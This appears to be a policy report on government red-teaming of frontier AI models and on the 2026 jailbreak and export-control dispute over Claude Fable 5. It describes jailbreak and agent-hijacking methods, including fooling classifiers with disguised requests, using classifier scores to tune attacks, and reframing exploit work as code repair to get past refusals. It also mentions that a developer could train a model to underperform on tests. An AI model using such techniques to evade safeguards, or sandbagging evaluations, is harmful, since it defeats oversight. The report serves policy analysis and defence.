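UK AISI and CAISI can reach developers much more easily than independent researchers can. They test models under standing agreements, work directly with the companies' technical staff, and often start before a model's public release. These agreements are voluntary, so what the institutes can examine depends largely on what each developer agrees to show them.

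### What the institutes can and cannot require

UK AISI studies what frontier models can do and how well their safeguards work. Its director, Adam Beaumont (2025), reported in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed dozens of weaknesses, including new universal jailbreaks. The British government has signed memoranda of understanding with the developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. Each memorandum includes commitments to work with the institute, but such memoranda are usually statements of intent rather than enforceable contracts.

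CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. It is the AI industry's main contact in the US government for testing and related research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Both institutes rely on developers' consent. The UK AI Security Institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and eWeek has reported that Anthropic kept one of its Claude models out of British pre-release testing. CAISI's agreements are meant to lead to voluntary improvements, so the developer decides whether and how to fix a weakness CAISI finds.

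Other parts of the US government have stronger powers than CAISI. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, used export controls to restrict Claude Fable 5. American developers may therefore have reasons to cooperate with CAISI even though no law requires them to submit models for testing.

### How a testing agreement works

The published cases follow roughly the same sequence:

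1. The developer gives the institute access to a model and its safeguards, often before release.
2. The testers look for weaknesses and report them privately to the developer.
3. The developer repairs the product, retrains a classifier or changes how it enforces its policies.
4. The testers attack the new version, and the cycle repeats.
5. Later, the developer publishes a general account that leaves out the details an attacker would need.

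OpenAI and Anthropic published such accounts on the same day in September 2025, and UK AISI added a short statement directing readers to them. The public therefore learned about these tests mainly from the companies whose products the institutes had tested.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites for a user. Early access helped CAISI's team learn how the system worked, and the team later attacked the released version.

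The team found two previously unknown software flaws. At first these seemed useless to an attacker because other protections in the product blocked their use. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an AI agent through material the agent reads. The complete attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

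A 50% success rate would be dangerous because an attacker could target many people. If ten users met the necessary conditions and the results were independent, the attack would have a 99.9% chance of succeeding against at least one of them. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

This attack would have harmed the person using ChatGPT Agent, so it was not a misuse jailbreak. It may have been fixed quickly partly because software flaws are often easier to fix than weak safeguards. Finding the attack took expertise in both conventional security and AI. A team with only conventional security expertise might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless.

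### UK AISI's tests of biological safeguards

In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards that OpenAI was preparing against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. After each set of findings, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and built special configurations so the institute could test them again.

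UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards. Some weaknesses were in the product around the model, where harmful content could enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testing only the model's refusals would not have revealed these gaps, and a more accurate classifier cannot catch content that never reaches it. Other reports led OpenAI to change how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. OpenAI also tested later versions of its monitoring against the universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found, some by hand and some with automated tools.

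Towards the end of testing, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they triggered many moderation flags while developing one. OpenAI had turned off account bans for them, and it argues that a real attacker would probably have attracted attention and eventually been banned.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the complete system substantially stronger than it was at the start. The argument about bans is weaker for an attacker who uses several accounts. UK AISI's testers later found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so experts could still find such attacks after the improvement.

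### What deep access adds

Anthropic let both institutes test several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, including those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers misled early classifiers with deceptive instructions, and they disguised harmful exchanges so that the classifiers did not recognise them. They also built an automated system that turned a less effective jailbreak into a universal one.

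Anthropic repaired some of these weaknesses individually, but one universal jailbreak exposed a problem in how the safeguards fitted together. Blocking that one technique would have left similar attacks possible, so Anthropic restructured the system. A private report can lead to such a redesign only if it explains how the attack works, because a sample of the harmful answers would show only that the safeguards had failed.

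Anthropic believes that deep access helped the testers find these problems. The company gave them versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack against a weakly protected version and adapt it to stronger ones. It also let them see the classifiers' scores. Suppose a classifier blocks anything that scores above 0.5, and a change to an attack lowers its score from 0.99 to 0.6. An ordinary user would see the same refusal both times, but a tester who sees the scores would know that the change had helped.

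The institutes also received descriptions of the safeguards' design, lists of known weaknesses and detailed rules about prohibited requests. During critical periods, they could talk to Anthropic daily. Anthropic found that this sustained work revealed more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation could.

This access creates a risk, because anyone who stole the documents would have a guide to attacking the safeguards. The institutes therefore have to protect what developers give them as well as their own findings.

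The two companies' accounts are good evidence that government testers found serious weaknesses and that developers acted on them, but weaker evidence of how well the arrangement works overall. Both companies had an interest in presenting it as a success, and they gave few details about how long repairs took, apart from the one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent.

### Agreements with more developers

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had made theirs in August 2024, and CAISI had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

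The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release, including in classified settings. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models not yet released. Developers frequently supplied versions with few or no safeguards so CAISI could measure dangerous capabilities directly.

Such tests do not measure the safeguards themselves, and NIST did not say how many of the 40 evaluations did.

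### The June 2 executive order

A month later, President Trump gave other agencies the leading role. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order dated June 2, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not mention CAISI. The lead agencies only have to consult the Commerce Department, which takes part through NIST's director.

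Under the order, the same agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. These partners might receive a model weeks before the public does, as some cyber defenders have with Anthropic's and Google's models, so the government's 30 days could end well before public release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, instead described the 30 days as a period before public release.

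Thirty days is a short time to improve safeguards through repeated testing. OpenAI's collaboration with UK AISI involved weekly meetings and lasted roughly three months. At that pace, thirty days would allow about four rounds. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials also encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to public release. Testers would then examine nearly the same system that customers receive, but the developer would have little time to redesign a weak safeguard.

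The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises the government to require a licence or permit before a developer releases a model. Just Security argued that the administration could lawfully have imposed such a requirement only under an existing statute or a new one passed by Congress.

But this clause limits only the powers that the section itself creates. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, such as export controls. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. By August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the framework was voluntary "in name only".

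### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Section 2(d) of the order created a clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. Its task is to coordinate searches for software vulnerabilities, confirm that the flaws are real, decide which repairs are most urgent and help distribute patches. The order does not mention jailbreaks.

The administration launched the clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, on July 14, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). In its announcement, the White House (2026) mentioned only finding and patching cyber vulnerabilities. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), GOLD EAGLE mainly coordinates repairs rather than ordering companies to make them, and at launch the administration had not said which agency would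 run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

The clearinghouse's procedures would also suit jailbreaks poorly. It can help many organisations install the same patch, but when a jailbreak is found, those organisations have no patch to install.

The clearinghouse probably covers software flaws like the two that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but not universal jailbreaks like those UK AISI found in OpenAI's products that year. If someone jailbroke a model and used it to discover a new flaw in a web browser, the clearinghouse could help repair the browser, but the jailbreak would need a separate report.

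In June 2026, Anthropic promised to notify the "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks, share its new safeguards so that the government could test them, and participate in the clearinghouse. It did not specify which agency would receive the jailbreak reports or set a deadline for sending them.

In the same month, CNAS argued that the government needed a standing process for jailbreak reports. It proposed that CAISI and the NSA handle individual reports and meet monthly with the developers to assess whether attackers or defenders were gaining ground. Participation in GOLD EAGLE would not provide either of these.

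### Who receives the findings

A finding becomes less detailed as it travels further from the testers.

| Recipient | What it can learn | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The tested developer | How the attack works and which safeguards failed | The testing agreement leaves repairs to the developer |
| The other institute | Results from joint work, such as the tests of Anthropic's classifiers | Neither institute's public statements list what they exchange |
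| Security agencies | Information about dangerous capabilities and serious weaknesses | Some of the work is classified, so outsiders cannot follow it |
| Other developers | Published research and general lessons | They may not hear about a particular jailbreak before its repair |
| The public | Developers' accounts and the institutes' public reports | These often omit the model's name, the technique or the date of repair |

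In the United States, experts from across the government can take part in CAISI's evaluations. CAISI also leads the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that regularly gives feedback on this work. In Britain, UK AISI has held briefings and exercises with national security partners to help them prepare for new AI capabilities.

Findings are least certain to be shared between developers. A jailbreak that UK AISI finds in one company's model may also work on another's, but the published accounts do not describe a procedure for warning the second company. The first company could choose to share the details through the Frontier Model Forum. An institute that tests several companies' models could also try the technique on each and report the results to each company separately, without revealing where it first worked.

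UK AISI can help more developers prepare by publishing research, such as its February 2026 work on automated attacks. But attackers also learn what is possible from published research, so the institute has to decide how much detail defenders need.

### Secret attacks and secret rules

Confidentiality is most justified while a jailbreak still works. It also helps testers get deep access, because developers are more willing to share lists of known weaknesses if the testers won't publish them. The government has a similar reason to classify its cyber benchmarks. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the "covered" designation.

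These arguments apply less clearly to the rules of the testing process. The administration completed its framework around the start of August 2026 and discussed it on August 4 with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. It decided to share the details only with participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People familiar with the meeting told Semafor that officials nevertheless planned a public event to promote the framework.

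Most public information about the framework comes from unnamed sources. They told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

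The framework excludes open models, although testing them before release is especially valuable because developers cannot recall them afterward. The exclusion might reflect a judgment that today's open models are not dangerous enough to need review, or a wish not to discourage their release. Without the text or an official explanation, outsiders cannot tell which.

Secrecy could also weaken the framework. Companies that officials did not brief may decline to participate because they do not know what they would be agreeing to. The secrecy also left allied governments unsure whether they could become trusted partners. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued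 that keeping the testing system secret conflicts with the rule of law.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of executive power, sued for the documents on September 1. It wanted to know what the framework contained, which companies were participating and what legal authority the government had. The group feared that officials could use an undisclosed process to favour some companies and punish others (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

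In September the two sides reached an agreement about the request, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published in November. In a letter dated October 30, the government said it was withholding all 30 relevant records, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes what the government's index lists:

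| Records | Pages | Some of the government's reasons for withholding them |
|---|---|---|
| The voluntary framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security and the confidentiality of internal deliberations |
| A draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority | 7 | The confidentiality of deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security and confidential business information |

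The reasons for secrecy are stronger for some of these records than for others. The 28 messages name organisations with early access to powerful models, and publishing those names could make the organisations targets for thieves. The names also came from confidential customer lists that companies had given the government.

There seems to be less reason to keep the entire framework secret. Some passages might reveal how the government protects models or which capabilities worry it most. But an attacker would gain little from knowing how a developer enters the process, how long a review takes or how to challenge a decision. The government says it cannot separate any part of the records for release, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that claim.

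The public has also had less access to test results. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented the executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models and share the results within the government.

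Later that month, Anthropic announced that CAISI researchers had tested both the original and the repaired safeguards for Fable 5 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI did not publish a report describing its tests or any remaining weaknesses, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's own account of the results.

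## The jailbreak report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict a frontier model already on sale, something it had never done before. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, while Anthropic and the government argued over how dangerous the jailbreak was.

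### Tests before the release

Fable 5 needed strong safeguards because of what the underlying model could do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in one test, the underlying model built a working exploit for part of the Firefox browser in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences. Requests that Fable 5's classifiers flagged went to Opus 4.8 instead, so the gap suggests how much an attacker could gain by getting past the classifiers.

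In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards. It tested the safeguards with offensive tasks, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and compromising a target system. Anthropic's older models could usually complete these tasks, so a failure by the new model would suggest that the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the skill.

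| Testers | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | It completed 5% of tasks, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's ordinary safeguards |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts produced two jailbreaks, each for a single task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions produced no jailbreak |
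| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | It exploited one Firefox vulnerability and completed several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours of attempts to create ransomware failed |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | It completed no task but found inconsistent blocking of borderline dual-use requests |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final cyber safeguards | It jailbroke single exchanges and partly extended the attack to longer tasks |

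These results suggest that the safeguards were strong, but much of the testing used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in. Bug bounty participants also could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, both of which a real attacker could do. Anthropic's own automated attacker could rewind, which makes its 5% result more informative.

On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model could do some work before they intervened.

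Most of these tests also used openly offensive tasks, whereas Amazon's researchers later got past the safeguards with requests that looked like ordinary software maintenance. The earlier result closest to this was ALICE's finding about borderline requests.

### The British result and the term "universal"

On the evening of June 12, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak. UK AISI's result seems to contradict this. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of malicious work as an agent, but the testers could not reliably get the model to complete a long task.

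Whether UK AISI's technique was a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. The system card defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. UK AISI's technique did not reliably complete the long tasks, so it did not meet this definition, and UK AISI did not call it universal. But on June 30, Anthropic used a looser definition, under which a universal jailbreak unlocks an entire class of harmful behaviour. A technique that works on questions about several kinds of hacking comes much closer to meeting this definition.

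The June 12 statement was therefore accurate under the system card's definition, but it was more reassuring than the card. Anthropic had expected the safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They did so for complete long tasks but lasted only hours for single questions.

Anthropic also said in the statement that the jailbreaks disclosed to it had produced either benign answers or minor findings that gave no help specific to Mythos. This claim is harder to reconcile with UK AISI's report of malicious steps, although UK AISI did not say whether a weaker model could have carried them out.

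UK AISI called its results interim and warned against comparing Fable 5 with other models based on the time taken. Its testers were still improving the attack when Anthropic released the model. On June 30, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

### How Amazon's report reached the White House

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023, according to GeekWire. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Amazon's report was passed on, based on interviews with more than half a dozen people involved.

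Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak within days of the release, and the company promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' frontier models.

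Amazon first reported the problem privately to the developer, which resembled coordinated disclosure. But the government learned of it before the two companies had agreed on a fix, because of a conversation that happened to be on Jassy's calendar. According to Fortune (2026), it is unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model.

At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The article does not name them or explain what they had found.

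Accounts of Friday differ. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models. Herrera and Nolan report that the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic could have guessed what officials meant, because Amazon had already told it about the jailbreak.

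| Part of the account | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers | Anthropic's public account |
| Jassy raised the finding with Bessent | Unnamed sources; Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with governments |
| At least five other companies called officials | Unnamed sources |
| Officials asked Anthropic for hours to withdraw the model | An unnamed official |
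| Anthropic had 90 minutes and no details | An unnamed source at Anthropic |
| The Commerce Department sent the order | Anthropic's statement and an unnamed US official |

The official in the last row spoke to Bloomberg, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

### The export-control directive

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12. It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had taken both models offline by about 10 p.m.

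The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that using one to cover every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

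The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

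Mayer Brown, a law firm, identifies several problems with applying these powers to Fable 5:

- The department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- Foreign users of Fable 5 sent requests to Anthropic's servers and never received the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands.
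- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not have had this power already.
- The military intelligence rule concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to citizens of every foreign country.

Lawyers disagreed about how serious these problems were. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A legal technology company with employees in Canada had been using Fable 5 and sued to overturn the order.

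The order was also poorly suited to the problem. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, so barring foreigners would not have stopped an American criminal from using it. The order also covered Mythos 5, which had few cyber safeguards to jailbreak and was available only to vetted organisations. Reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access could explain why Mythos 5 was included, but the government did not publish its reasons.

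### What the researchers had shown

Much of what the public knows about the technique comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty. Anthropic gave her the paper and asked for her opinion. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic passage quoted by Willison (2026). She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she had ties to both Anthropic and the government.

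Moussouris explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to look for security problems, but complied when they asked it to repair the code. They then turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several further steps and was partly done by hand.

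Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work. A script that tests a fix may have to try to trigger the flaw, so the same code can help a defender or an attacker. This may explain why Anthropic described one result as code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic then tried the same work on other models. Models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin.

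This comparison is strong evidence that the examples in the paper gave attackers little help, but weaker evidence about the technique itself, because known and planted flaws may be much easier to find than the unknown ones that Mythos excels at finding. If the technique had led Fable 5 to flaws that weaker models miss, it would have unlocked an ability that Anthropic intended to block. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not publish a test on harder targets.

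### The government's case

The administration had grounds for taking the report seriously. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public without strong safeguards. According to CNAS, what officials called a "highly credible trusted partner" had got past those safeguards within days. Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem.

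Officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, CyberScoop reported. They could not be sure how far the technique would reach. An attacker might steal data or disable systems within hours, whereas the government could restore access to the model later. On this view, a short suspension was justified to allow time to investigate.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. CNAS reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately do either.

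Trust between the government and Anthropic was already low. The government had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, but Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5's release, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. If so, the jailbreak report strengthened an existing case for controls.

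Anthropic and the administration had also been fighting over military use of the company's models. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought to bar their use for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Just Security noted that some people therefore suspected the government of singling Anthropic out. An official gave Axios a different explanation, saying that no other company's model surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

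### Anthropic's case and the missing evidence

Anthropic objected that the government had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of one narrow jailbreak. Every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

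Many security specialists agreed that the order was a mistake. Moussouris and others signed an open letter asking the Commerce Department to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. She argued that removing the capability described in the paper would make the model worse at fixing software. Because the other signatories had not read the paper, their letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of what the jailbreak could do.

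Danny Jenkins, head of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less capable Claude model to carry out a complete ransomware attack in a demonstration. His account supports the view that attackers did not need Fable 5 for some kinds of harm, but it does not show what they could do with a jailbroken Fable 5.

Separately, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and said that several AI agents working together had got Fable 5 to give useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, according to SecurityWeek. CyberScoop reported that a second researcher's jailbreak claim, as well as Amazon's, had alarmed the administration. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear whether UK AISI's result had contributed to the decision.

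Neither Amazon nor the government has published the Amazon paper. The government also did not release its order or its own assessment of the danger, although Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter. Moussouris appears to be the only outside expert who has read the paper.

Based on the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about what the paper showed. But nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic or from an expert Anthropic gave the paper to. The government may have had stronger evidence from the other companies that called, or from its own tests, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

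### How the dispute ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the problem was serious but "should be easily resolved". By Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible.

On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners, which the government had approved, resume using Mythos 5, the less protected of the two models. The letter also let foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic use it. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1.

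The settlement did not require perfect safeguards. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier fails to block it, Anthropic expects the model's answers to lack the detail an attacker would need. Users receive a notice when the classifier blocks a request.

Moussouris had predicted that any repair would hurt defenders, and Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how many more, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the added protection justifies the extra false positives. After the relaunch, Moussouris criticised "trigger-happy guardrails" that slow defenders down while the flaws in their software remain.

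Anthropic says the new classifier mostly blocks harmless work. Its value to the public depends on whether the jailbreak technique could also have produced something worse.

According to Anthropic, CAISI retested the safeguards and found them very strong both before and after the change. The original safeguards could still have had a serious gap despite being strong overall, so this finding doesn't necessarily weaken the case for the order.

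Anthropic also made commitments to the government:

- **Early access:** For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give chosen agencies expanded access before broad release. They can test both the model and its safeguards, with help from Anthropic's staff.
- **Rapid notice:** Besides reporting significant jailbreaks and sharing the repaired safeguards, Anthropic will notify the government of significant patterns of misuse and send it reports on attackers before publishing them.
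- **Joint research:** It will create teams to work on government priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- **Common standards:** It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic also said that it was creating a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

The new commitment to rapid notice depends on what counts as "significant". Anthropic regarded the Amazon finding as minor, so the commitment might not have required it to tell the government about the report that caused the dispute. An agreed severity scale would make the commitment clearer.

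### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government next intervened before a model was released. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The article relied on an unnamed source, but OpenAI confirmed the next day, June 26, that it was limiting the launch at the government's request.

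*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations received access. OpenAI did not name them. News reports described them as government-approved, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. Approval would have let officials decide who could use the model.

OpenAI agreed to the limits because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. It objected to making such a process permanent, on the grounds that the process keeps useful tools from developers, businesses and defenders. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

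Nobody had publicly reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 when the government made its request. UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks during private testing before the July launch, but OpenAI did not cite them as the reason for the limits. The case therefore looks more like caution about a new level of capability than a response to one finding.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by the legal site Lawfare in October, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Conner is a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, where he had set out the argument in August.

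Conner considers the export controls on Fable 5, the limits on GPT-5.6 and the secret framework for reviewing models before release together. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together they had the same effect, because developers now know that refusing a "voluntary" request could have consequences.

He also worries that, without public rules, a president could give one political party's organisation early access but not the other's, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. These examples are hypothetical. He accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions with disclosure and court review.

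People with different politics reached similar conclusions. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, described the executive order as creating an involuntary approval system for frontier models. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration.

This official's comment is some of the best evidence for the argument, though the official was unnamed. But no general law prohibits releasing a model without permission, and OpenAI described its decision as cooperating with a request. Most models also fall well below the level that concerned officials.

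"De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government treated the most capable models in June and July 2026. But the arrangement lacked much of what makes licensing predictable, such as public criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Developers could not know in advance which findings would lead to another order.

### The proposal for a standing process

CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to handle jailbreak reports through a permanent process. They would reproduce and rate each jailbreak, share the result across the government, and decide when disclosure is safe.

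Such a process could have helped in June. The central dispute was whether weaker models could do the same work, and government testers could have checked this directly. A first answer need not have taken long, since Anthropic said on the day of the order that it had confirmed GPT-5.5 could do the work. The testers could also have tried variations and harder targets to examine what Anthropic's published comparison left open. Meanwhile, officials could have asked for a narrower step, such as limiting access to users with verified identities.

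The proposal sets no deadline for an assessment, and officials who fear an imminent attack may not wait for the assessment. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pushing for controls on Anthropic before Amazon's report, so Anthropic might not have trusted the agency to be neutral. CNAS does not explain what legal power would let the government decide when independent researchers may publish their findings. Even with an agreed severity rating, officials would have to decide how much disruption to accept to prevent a possible attack.

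In late July, Rasser wrote in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the United States still had no trusted, standard process for evaluating such risks or choosing a proportionate remedy. By early December, parts of such a process existed, but the government had not announced one that combined them.

| What CNAS proposed | Nearest public arrangement by early December 2026 |
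|---|---|
| Monthly meetings with developers about attacks and defences | None announced |
| One place in government to receive reports | Anthropic has promised to notify the government, but no agency has a public role as the recipient |
| Reproducing each jailbreak and testing it on other models | CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards, but has announced no routine procedure across companies |
| A government severity rating | The Frontier Model Forum has proposed an industry rating system |
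| A response matched to the rating | None announced |

The secret framework might contain some of the missing parts, but its purpose is access before release (De Mooy, 2026), and Amazon reported the jailbreak after Fable 5 went on sale.

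## When the law requires a report to government

The US government learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak because Amazon's chief executive mentioned it on a call about something else. No American AI law required Amazon or Anthropic to report it. Several laws now require developers to report safety incidents to a government, but they mostly define an incident by the harm it has done, so they usually don't cover a serious weakness that nobody has exploited.

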